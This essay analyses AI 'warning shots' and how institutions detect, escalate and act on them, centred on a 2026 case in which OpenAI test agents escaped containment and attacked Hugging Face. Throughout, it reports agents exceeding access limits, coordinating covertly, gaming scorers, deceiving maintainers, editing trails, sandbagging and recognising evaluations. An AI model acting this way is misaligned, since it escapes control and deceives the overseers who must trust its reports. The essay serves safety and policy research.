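# Building institutional capacity to act on AI warning shots

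## What an AI warning shot is, and the steps between a danger sign and a response

An AI warning shot is an event that reveals a serious danger from artificial intelligence while there is still time to respond. The phrase comes from military and police work, where someone deliberately fires wide to make others stop. An AI warning shot may be an accident, a test result or a piece of odd behaviour that nobody intended as a warning, so people have to recognise it as one.

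Much of the current worry is about AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision by writing and running code, browsing the web and sending messages. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, test their agents before release and also use them internally. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many people called the incident a warning shot.

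Preparing for such events can fail because there is no early sign of the danger, or because people see the sign and do not act on it. A good definition of "warning shot" distinguishes between these two failures, unlike the earliest definition.

### Where the phrase comes from

That definition comes from *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, a question that the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2020) posted to an online forum for safety researchers. He counted any event that makes a substantial fraction of the relevant people, such as governments and AI researchers, much more worried about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI ends or permanently cripples human civilisation. To qualify, an event had to change the minds of more than half of the sceptics. His example was a system about as smart as a very smart politician that escapes and tries to take over the world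 but succeeds only in North Korea. He thought such cases implausible because few systems would be capable enough to frighten people but not to win, and those few would probably wait for a better chance. One commenter replied that this standard was too strict, since COVID-19 would probably not meet it as a warning about worse pandemics. The commenter expected many lesser failures, such as AI employees embezzling funds and AI assistants threatening their users.

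The bar is high. According to a comment on another forum post, *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a study of AI sceptics found that even a series of events that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25%. A bigger problem is that Kokotajlo's definition includes the reaction. A frightening event that everybody ignores therefore doesn't count as a warning shot, which makes it impossible to ask whether institutions act on warning shots. It is better to define the event by what it reveals and treat the reaction separately.

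The essayist Gwern would object to that. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes a passage about the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, in which Gwern called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because nothing bad happened that time, some people can see a warning where others see a minor bug that is easily patched. This seems right as an account of how people react. But whether an agent left its test environment, and whether later agents will have more ability and wider access, are still factual questions, even when people disagree about the answers.

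Writers also disagree about how much harm a warning shot has to do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build advanced AI, uses the phrase for a limited disaster, a "Chernobyl moment". The careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, on its page *'Warning shots' for AI*, applies it to the Hugging Face attack, which the charity says did no major damage to the company's systems or customers. Ajeya Cotra, one of the attack's outside investigators, used the phrase in the same way. According to The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety*, she was not sure that another warning shot as clear would come before it was too late.

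People can agree that an event was a warning but have different dangers in mind. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) dealt mostly with misuse by criminals and foreign intelligence services, who might soon run similar attacks with models that anyone can download. 80,000 Hours wrote about developers losing control of their own agents. These dangers need different remedies (better network defences for misuse, better oversight of agents for loss of control), so anyone who calls an event a warning shot should say which danger it warns about.

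### The other terms

This section uses an invented case to illustrate most of the definitions. A developer gives an agent a slow program and asks it to make the program pass a speed test.

*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues in practice and what its developers or users intend. If the agent rewrites the speed test so that any program passes, it is pursuing a passing result instead of the faster program its developer wanted.

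A *precursor* is a milder or earlier form of a dangerous behaviour that appears before the harmful form. For example, rewriting a speed test could be a precursor of rewriting the activity logs that supervisors rely on. IST's *Q&A* (2026) is an interview with three authors of a report by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. In it, Mariami Tkeshelashvili describes models in research settings that deceive evaluators or modify code to avoid shutdown. She adds that some such behaviours already appear in products, where people often dismiss them as glitches. People who hold the visible-precursor view think dangerous misalignment will show recognisable earlier signs like these, while those who hold the silent-onset view think it may show none until it is too late to respond.

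An *incident* is any event in which an AI system causes harm or breaches a safeguard, whatever the cause. A hospital chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose because of a database error has caused an incident, even though no misalignment was involved. A *control incident* is an incident in which an AI agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that breach the limits its operator set. An agent that finds a password and uses it to enter another company's server has caused one. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out a similar definition that three US agencies published in October 2026. The agencies call these "SI" control incidents because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

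A *near miss* is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. For example, an AI agent being tested finds a password and drafts a plan to use it, but the test happens to end before the agent acts.

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated action if a stated danger sign or capability appears. A developer might promise to stop all tests of a model if any agent reaches the internet from a sealed environment. The *trigger* is the observation that puts the promise into effect, in this case a log entry that shows the connection.

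Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed definitions of "loss of control" and found no common one. They expect this to cause false alarms over trivial events and to make early warning shots hard to identify. Their own scheme has three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as can be, such as human extinction. A warning shot can be a deviation or a bounded loss of control, but after a strict one it would be too late to act on the warning. IST's five-level scale puts a similar boundary between levels 3 and 4, where the ability to reverse course may start to break down.

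### Three kinds of sign

A danger sign can be a result from a capability test, a misaligned action caught in testing or internal use, or harm in the outside world.

A capability result shows that a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a simulated company network when testers ask it to. Testers can get such results early and repeat them at little risk. The result shows how much damage a misaligned model of that ability could do, but not whether this model is misaligned, since it was following instructions. If the model fails at the task, that is less reassuring than a similar result would be for other technologies. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that planes and nuclear plants never try to appear safer than they are, whereas a sufficiently sophisticated AI system could.

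Misaligned actions are better evidence because they show what a system does without being asked. 80,000 Hours reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, examined its own cyber tests and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs. One of these actions was an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project.

Even so, such an action needs interpreting. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 test runs and disclosed three cases in which its models had intruded on real companies, which it attributed to a misconfiguration at an outside evaluator. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* adds that the models' instructions described an offline simulation, but the test machines were connected to the internet. An agent that attacks what it takes for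 a practice target may be doing what it was asked to do. Before calling the action misaligned, investigators would have to establish what the agent had reason to believe and whether it continued after the evidence changed.

A clean record in testing is even harder to interpret. Carlsmith retells a case from simulated evolution in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from multiplying too fast. He measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating whenever they were in the test. Ofria then randomised the test's inputs, and the organisms evolved to speed up their replication only some of the time, so some escaped deletion. Selection produced this behaviour without any organism planning it. Carlsmith also notes that a system whose good behaviour in testing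 is genuine can still meet inputs and opportunities after release that no test covered.

Harm in the outside world is the hardest sign to dismiss. It proves that the safeguards failed, but not why. Somebody may have misused the system, or it may have suffered what Stix and colleagues call a "pure malfunction", a fault with no misalignment behind it. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) offers a useful test for whether misalignment was the cause, which is to ask if the incident would still have happened without it. The paper uses a language model to apply this test to 482 cases of a task involved in an AI incident. It defines "misalignment" loosely, as a mismatch with the traits workers prefer, such as an AI that was too imaginative when they wanted a practical one, but the same question can be asked about misalignment in the stricter sense.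 Answering it requires good records of what the system did.

Harm also tends to come late. Carlsmith compares a collapsed bridge, whose damage does not spread, with an escaped engineered virus, which grows harder to contain as it spreads. He thinks AI systems that seek power against their developers' wishes resemble the virus. If that is right, waiting for harm as proof uses up the time when the problem could still be contained.

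### From sign to response

Several steps lie between a sign and a response, and different people are responsible for them.

1. A sign occurs: an agent does something it should not, or a test gives a worrying result.
2. Somebody detects it. Developer staff who run the monitors and read the logs usually have the best view. Outside evaluators see what happens in their own tests, and an affected party, such as a company whose servers an agent has entered, may notice before the developer does.
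3. Somebody recognises it as serious. This falls to whichever engineer, researcher or evaluator first has to choose between "bug" and "warning".
4. It reaches someone with authority, such as a head of safety, a chief executive or a regulator.
5. That person or body decides what to do. A developer can halt a test or withdraw a model; a regulator can order either one only where the law allows it.
6. Staff carry out the decision. Engineers stop the agents, cancel stolen passwords and close the gap, sometimes with the help of customers and hosting companies.

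Two examples from 2026 show failures at different steps. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper that applies theories of organisational failure to that year's incidents, reports that Anthropic's first scan of its test transcripts missed one of four incidents, which is a failure of detection. OpenAI staff did observe signals in late May, weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but did not escalate them to the people who needed them. The paper relies on the companies' own accounts, so there may be other, undisclosed failures.

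Regulators mostly depend on others to tell them about danger signs. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards institute, distinguishes two ways of doing this. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated government body, which alerts an authority to a current sign. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, which helps people recognise later signs.

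A danger sign can easily fail to lead to action even when every step in between is fairly reliable. Suppose each of the five steps after the sign works 90% of the time and failures are independent. The chance that a sign leads to action is then 0.9^5, or about 59%. Real failures probably cluster, since a company that monitors carelessly may well decide carelessly too. In that case, the average chance across companies would be higher than 59%, but the chance at careless companies would be much lower.

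### Lead time and response time

Even when every step works, the response can come too late. *Lead time* is the time between the first detectable sign and the harm it warns of. *Response time* is the total time taken to detect the sign, pass it on, decide and act. A warning is useful only if response time is shorter than lead time. Both are measured from when the sign could first have been detected, so each day that nobody checks the logs uses up a day of lead time.

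In a hypothetical case, an agent gets around a network restriction in a test. If nothing changes, agents of the same kind will do serious damage outside the company 60 days later, so the lead time is 60 days.

| Step | Prompt response (days) | Slightly slower (days) | Late detection (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the sign | 14 | 21 | 72 |
| Recognise it as serious | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Pass it to someone with authority | 5 | 9 | 5 |
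| Decide | 14 | 18 | 14 |
| Carry out the decision | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Response time | 47 | 67 | 105 |
| Margin against 60 days | 13 to spare | 7 too late | 45 too late |

In the slightly slower case, each step takes at most a week longer than in the prompt case, and probably nobody involved would feel they had been slow. But the delays add up to 20 days, which is enough to make the sign useless.

The 72 days in the last column comes from a real case. In TechRadar, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga cites Anthropic's statement that a false tip one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for that long. He also reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach and that Google took roughly four months to confirm one involving its Gemini model. These delays occur at different points in the chain, so they can't simply be added together, but any one of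 them would have used up all 60 days.

An organisation can use drills to measure and shorten its response time. But it has to guess the lead time, because the harm has not happened yet and never will if the response works. The guess may need to be very short. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, MeriTalk reports. If the lead time is only hours, a committee has no time to meet, so the response has to be decided beforehand.

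## When preparing for warning shots pays off

A danger sign leads to a useful response only if every step in between works, and there has to be a sign in the first place. The chance that preparing for warning shots averts a disaster is therefore a product of four factors:

P(disaster averted) = P(precursor appears in time) × P(it is seen, given that it appears) × P(it is recognised and passed on, given that it is seen) × P(action is timely and works, given the rest)

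Nobody knows the real values, but made-up ones show how the product behaves.

| Case | Appears in time | Seen | Recognised and passed on | Action works | Disaster averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| Action twice as likely to work | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| Precursors rare | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.006 |
| Precursors rare, everything else perfect | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

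With the starting values, institutions avert 6% of the disasters that would otherwise happen. Doubling the last factor doubles that to 12%. If precursors appear in time in only 5% of cases, the share averted falls to 0.6%. Even flawless monitoring, reporting and response would then avert only 5%, less than the 6% that mediocre institutions avert in the first row.

A company could achieve some of that 6% without preparation, by improvising. If an improvised response has a 0.2 chance of working, compared with 0.4 for a prepared one, an unprepared company would achieve 3%, and preparation adds the other three percentage points. That benefit is large if the disaster could kill millions of people, and small if the harm is easy to repair.

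Money and effort can raise the last three factors. The first depends mainly on how misalignment develops, which the visible-precursor and silent-onset views disagree about. Someone who can't decide between the views can average the results under each. Suppose the first factor is 0.8 if the visible-precursor view is right and 0.05 if the silent-onset view is right. In the silent case, signs would also be fainter and time shorter, so suppose the chance of seeing the signs falls to 0.3 and the chance that action works falls to 0.2. The products are then 0.096 and 0.0015, which average about 0.049. This uncertainty therefore roughly halves the value of preparing. Someone would have to be nearly certain of the silent-onset view to dismiss preparation.

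The middle factors can fail even when precursors appear. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI agents made about 17,000 edits to an obscure German programming wiki in May and June 2026, using it to share answers and ways to escape their test environments. Independent researchers did not publish the evidence until September. In another case, the sign was public but received hardly any attention. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay on the policy reaction to the Hugging Face attack, notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already broken out of a test environment by April and posted on public web pages without instruction. Anthropic disclosed this deep inside a 244-page document about the model.

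### The silent-onset case

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone. On the page *Will there be warning shots?* in the book's online supplement, they answer "maybe", but they think the most dangerous systems will give none.

The argument is that if a misaligned system wants something its developers would not allow, and understands that they can retrain it or shut it down, it does best by behaving well until misbehaviour can succeed. A system capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. So any AI disaster that people survive and learn from would almost certainly come from a much weaker system.

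Testing might not expose such a system either. Developers can't give a model a real chance to seize power, so they have to simulate one, and a capable model may notice that it isn't real. It would then behave well in the test for the same reason it behaves well elsewhere. The simulated organisms that evolved to stop replicating during tests did something similar without any understanding.

The change from harmless to unstoppable may also be quick. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. There may be no stage at which a system does something unmistakably alarming while it is still too weak to be dangerous. If there is such a stage but it lasts only a few weeks, most institutions would not respond before it ended.

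Yudkowsky and Soares list many warning signs that today's systems have already shown, including Claude models that cheated on coding problems and an OpenAI model that tried to overwrite its successor. They complain that each sign came in the least worrying form possible: in a contrived setting, in a small fraction of runs, from a model that may have been playing a role. They expect a slightly more competent attempt next year to seem like old news. They also expect unmistakable signs to be rare and people to dismiss the ambiguous ones, which makes both the first and third factors in the arithmetic small.

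They doubt the last factor too. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to worn insulation on a wire near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven missions NASA later sent to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, nobody can do a comparable analysis, so the developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare. This half of their case seems stronger because it relies on how developers handle faults now rather than on guesses about a future superintelligence.

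The argument that an AI would wait for the right moment depends on the AI having a lasting goal, patience and a good estimate of its own chances. A superintelligence would presumably have all three, but the systems that come shortly before it may not.

### The visible-precursor case

The visible-precursor view builds on that gap. Skill at deception probably develops by degrees, so systems that try to hide their aims and fail should appear before any system that can hide them perfectly. Companies run enormous numbers of agents, so even a rare failure will turn up somewhere. An agent that overestimates its chances will act too early, and one that cares only about finishing its current task has no reason to wait for a better opportunity.

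Most known misbehaviour is short-sighted in this way. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study with OpenAI, describes the covert actions it observed as mostly reactions to the situation at hand. It found no evidence of models pursuing longer-term misaligned goals on their own initiative.

People who hold the silent-onset view can accept all of that. They would also expect a record full of impatient cheats, because patient ones don't get caught. The disagreement is about whether long-term scheming grows out of the kind of cheating seen today. If an agent that cheats on a task is an early version of one that seizes power, then precursors are plentiful. If scheming arises separately, in systems already good enough to conceal it, today's cheating is weak evidence of when it will arrive.

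### The evidence so far

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, has catalogued many clumsy failures. For its Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It combined benchmark results and eight open-ended challenges with private information from the companies about how they use and monitor agents. A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past its monitoring software.

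According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The agents were much better at engineering than at stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

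METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the catalogue behind the report, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents (mostly Anthropic's) and two from companies that reported them anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misalignment. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its limits and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

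METR's catalogue of 44 incidents is good evidence that precursors exist. It is much weaker evidence that all precursors are visible, because it includes only incidents that somebody noticed. An agent that successfully erased its traces would not appear in it. METR says it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. The total also doesn't show how often incidents occur, because METR chose only the most interesting of more than 100 cheating solutions from its own tests.

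The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a more serious case in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 exercise that compared two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in 122 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The models took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The 21% is not a reliable rate, because most of the activity came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused the accounts and files it had left behind.

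That agent invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic, and staff stopped everything. Up to this point, the incident is a clear example of a visible precursor, a conspicuous attempt that failed. But the agent was also already hiding things from people, though not well. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. AISI also isn't certain when the agent understood that its targets were real.

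The third piece of evidence concerns *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In a 2025 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The share of samples in which the model explicitly reasoned about being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. In separate experiments on OpenAI's o3 model, the researchers altered this kind of reasoning and found that reasoning about being evaluated caused the model to take fewer covert actions. A test of a model that reasons this way therefore partly measures how it behaves when it thinks someone is watching.

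This supports the silent-onset view more than the other two findings do, because it shows part, though not all, of the mechanism the view needs. Apollo Research adds that models often guessed a test's purpose wrongly and sometimes misbehaved after guessing it correctly. Later results conflict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which a model's statement that it was being tested had little effect on its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites other studies that link such statements, or just knowledge of how tests work, to safer behaviour. Researchers also mostly count what models write down. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few such statements in its tests but treats the count as a lower bound, since a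 model may recognise a test without mentioning it. That bound will become less useful if models' written reasoning gets harder to read.

All three findings come from systems that could not hide their misconduct for long or did not try to. The two views make similar predictions about those systems and differ about later, more capable ones, so more evidence of the same kind will not decide between them. A better test would track how well successive models conceal misconduct. The visible-precursor view would become more plausible if the monitors in use at the time still easily caught each generation's attempts to hide, and less plausible if investigators began finding misconduct only by accident, months later.

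### Whether the Hugging Face attack was the last warning

Ajeya Cotra is unsure that another warning as clear will come in time, because she thinks AI agents may get better at concealment very soon. Her argument begins with how quickly their cheating has changed. Six months before the July attack, a typical publicly documented case involved one agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. In July, over a thousand agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another cooperated for days to fool the program that scored them. To Cotra, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (quoted in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?*, 2026).

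She thinks another jump of that size could lead agents to set up a lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company, and she expects frontier agents to be capable of this within about six months. The deployment could weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models as they arrive. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents could come to control it. They might leave no clear sign of what they were doing. The agents in July made little effort to deceive human investigators because they were trying to fool an automated scorer, but she thinks they could easily have done more. Companies might also play down what they find.

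Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also calls the attack a wake-up call in *Import AI 471* (Clark, 2026). He is most worried by how the agents cooperated. They changed their goals as a group, and some sacrificed their own results for the others. He thinks AI systems may coordinate better and faster than humans.

Heidy Khlaaf rejects this reading. She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, and a former OpenAI safety engineer who has also audited nuclear plants. In the same interview with PBS, she said that OpenAI trained agents to break into systems, gave them an impossible task and left them unmonitored in an insecure environment. She was not surprised that the agents collaborated, because developers train them to, and she said their talk of sacrifice may imitate old hacker message boards in the training data. She also objected that the outside investigators,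 who had the agents' messages and written reasoning but no system logs, had too little evidence to establish intent. She thinks talk of rogue AI lets OpenAI avoid blame for negligence. Common Dreams reported that she had earlier attributed the behaviour to "faulty reward functions", meaning that training had rewarded the wrong thing.

Others see a security failure as well. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied on a single judgement of the model's intent at the start of the test, when it should have reassessed the risk each time the agents gained a new tool or ability (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). OpenAI drew lessons of both kinds in its technical report, including that security controls must be independent of one another and that reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way nobody intended, is a common problem.

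Khlaaf may well be right about the causes, but the attack would still be a warning shot. An agent that pursues a badly chosen reward instead of what its developer wanted is misaligned in the sense used here, whether or not it has anything like intent. Chernobyl, which she mentions as a case of negligence rather than intelligence, was also a warning about reactors.

Khlaaf and Cotra disagree mainly about what happens next. If poor engineering explains the attack, then better-built test environments and ordinary monitoring should prevent most repeats, and any that still occur should be as easy to see as this one. If capable agents tend to attack in this way whenever a task is hard enough, better engineering will only remove the obvious cases. Some of AISI's tasks were misconfigured so that the agent wrongly believed there was no legitimate solution, which fits Khlaaf's account. But in some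 runs the agent misbehaved even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly, so a seemingly impossible task can't be the whole explanation. Poor engineering may still have contributed to those runs, because AISI had also left the internet open and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

Cotra's forecast extrapolates from a few striking cases, and "more than 50% of the way" is an impression that nobody can measure. METR's finding that agents were poor at stealth also suggests that the next large incident may still be easy to detect. But an institution that relies on this is betting that stealth will improve slowly, and METR itself expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. The investigation METR has proposed could help narrow the dispute. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause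 investigations*, outside researchers would rerun the models involved and search the training data for whatever had encouraged the behaviour.

### False reassurance

A clean record from a monitor is stronger evidence of safety on the visible-precursor view than on the silent-onset view. Suppose 20 of 100 AI systems are dangerously misaligned, and a monitor never raises a false alarm. On the visible-precursor view, it might catch 18 of the 20. Two of the 82 systems with a clean record would then be dangerous, so a clean record cuts the risk from 20% to about 2%. On the silent-onset view, the monitor might catch only two of the 20. Then 18 of the 98 systems with a clean record would be dangerous, and the risk would still be about 18%.

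Repeating the test hardly helps if a system passes by recognising it, because it will probably recognise the next one too. A lack of warning signs after retraining is especially hard to interpret. When Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 to avoid covert actions, the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the share of samples in which o3 reasoned about being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from o3 recognising the test. More generally, training may remove a hidden aim or teach a model to hide it better, and the test result looks the same in both cases.

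Clean test results can count for more if a model is too weak to deceive its testers. According to METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from its assessment. But Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of the same model, according to *Scheming research*, its list of findings on new models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator, apparently Apollo, that declined because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The argument also depends on the model showing its full ability in tests, and Apollo had already found a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 deliberately underperforming.

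Readers can also take a clean result to mean more than it does. On 9 July 2026, Apollo's entry for GPT-5.6 Sol reported no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with. That same week, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models behind the Hugging Face attack. This does not contradict Apollo's finding, because Apollo was asking a narrower question and a more capable unreleased model also took part in the attack. But anyone who took the entry to mean that the model was safe to leave unsupervised would have been badly wrong.

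False reassurance can make preparation harmful. In the earlier example, preparation on the silent-onset view averts only 0.15% of disasters. If a developer gives its agents wider access because a monitor has detected nothing, and this increases the chance of disaster by one percentage point, the monitor has done more harm than good. Developers can avoid this by treating an alarm as a reason to stop, but not going ahead just because there hasn't been one.

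### What is worth building if there is no clear sign

Some measures are useful even if the silent-onset view is right. One is the ability to stop systems quickly, because it affects the first factor in the arithmetic as well as the last. With a shorter response time, more precursors count as appearing "in time". AISI ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun up to three days earlier. Detecting the activity therefore took far longer than stopping the agents, and AISI is now building monitors that watch tests as they run.

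Containment does not require a warning sign. If an agent can reach only the few websites its task needs, it can do less damage whether it is misaligned, malfunctioning or following a criminal's orders. AISI concluded that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits. Khlaaf and Cotra could both support containment despite their disagreement. Containment also makes it harder for misbehaviour to succeed, so a system waiting for an opportunity to misbehave has to wait longer.

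Developers can also base commitments on what a model can do, without waiting for it to misbehave. For example, a developer can promise to tighten security once a model can break into a well-defended network. This works even if the model has never misbehaved, as long as testers can get it to show its real ability. Yudkowsky and Soares would go much further and halt frontier development now, because they expect every safeguard to fail against a superintelligence. They still want governments to prepare for warning shots, since a shock is more likely to lead to a useful policy if officials already have one ready.

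Stopping agents quickly depends on keeping the shutdown controls out of their reach. METR judged that agents in early 2026 could not keep a rogue deployment running against a determined effort to shut it down, but that judgement applied only to those agents and the systems of the companies it assessed. In July, according to 80,000 Hours, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters.

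## The signs OpenAI saw before its agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI staff noticed their agents misbehaving at least three times in the seven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Because staff saw these warning signs in time, the case mainly tests the steps after detection.

The agents behind the attack were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, a model must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI gave the agents no direct internet access and meant them to work separately. It also switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the most the models could do. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. All of them could download software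 packages from a shared internal service, which they misused to leave one another messages and to reach the internet.

### Timeline

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, except the date Hugging Face cut the agents off, which comes from METR. The last column counts from 11 July, when agents first broke into Hugging Face's systems.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since previous row | Days from the break-in |
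|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | In a training run, an agent leaves the first note asking other agents for help | – | 60 before |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an internal team notices | 14 | 46 before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 32 | 14 before |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the shared service | 8 | 6 before |
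| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests | 2 | 4 before |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | 1 | 3 before |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 3 | 0 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts them off | 2 | 2 after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 3 | 5 after |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert and staff begin to stop the tests | 3 | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | 1 | 9 after |
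| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | 1 | 10 after |

Accounts of the attack's dates differ. Neither company had given an exact date as of 24 July, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes Reuters, which dated the agents' escape to 9 July and the attack to 11 July. OpenAI's later report puts the first contact with the internet just after midnight on 8 July and describes another breakout late on 9 July, so either date for the escape is defensible. The end date is also slightly unclear, since METR found that many of the agents' runs stopped on 12 July, while OpenAI records intrusions into 13 July. OpenAI let the outside investigators examine the period starting on 26 June, because agents first gained administrator access to the shared service then. If the incident is counted from that day, it was already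 two weeks old when it reached Hugging Face.

If the first detectable sign was the one the team noticed in late May, the lead time was about 46 days and the response time, measured until OpenAI began stopping the tests, was about 54 days. One could argue that the note of 12 May was already detectable, which would make the lead time 60 days and the response time 68. The response was eight days late either way, because an earlier starting point lengthens both times by the same amount.

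### Late May: a sighting that did not reach the right people

The first signs came from training runs for several new research models, one of which later drove the attack. Some tasks in these runs needed files that the agents could not get. Stuck agents began looking for other ways to get them, and on 13 May one used a Hugging Face access token that a stranger had accidentally made public.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI does not name the team or say how it interpreted this or whom it told. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July incident did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. The team therefore detected the sign, but the information did not reach someone with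 authority. The team may also have failed to recognise the sign as serious, but OpenAI's account does not give enough detail to tell.

A simple rule would probably have stopped the runs. If any agent reached the internet without permission, staff would pause the run and tell a named person, who alone could restart it. OpenAI had an incident response plan, but the company concedes that agents' misbehaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents. An employee who sees an agent leaving notes for other agents may reasonably be unsure who should handle it.

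Also on 26 May, agents in a different research project found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack. But it was a close precursor, because the agents used strangers' credentials without permission on Hugging Face, which other OpenAI agents attacked 46 days later. OpenAI does not report that anyone noticed at the time.

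### 27 June: a correct diagnosis and no stop

On 27 June, a security tool detected something scanning OpenAI's internal research network. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The responders now knew most of what they needed to know, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped, and it continued.

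OpenAI does not explain this advice. One possible reason is that ExploitGym tells agents to hack, so an agent that probes its surroundings may seem only slightly too keen, whereas the same behaviour from an agent filling in a spreadsheet would be alarming. The responders also did not know that agents had gained administrator access to the shared service the day before. Staff did not discover this until 5 July.

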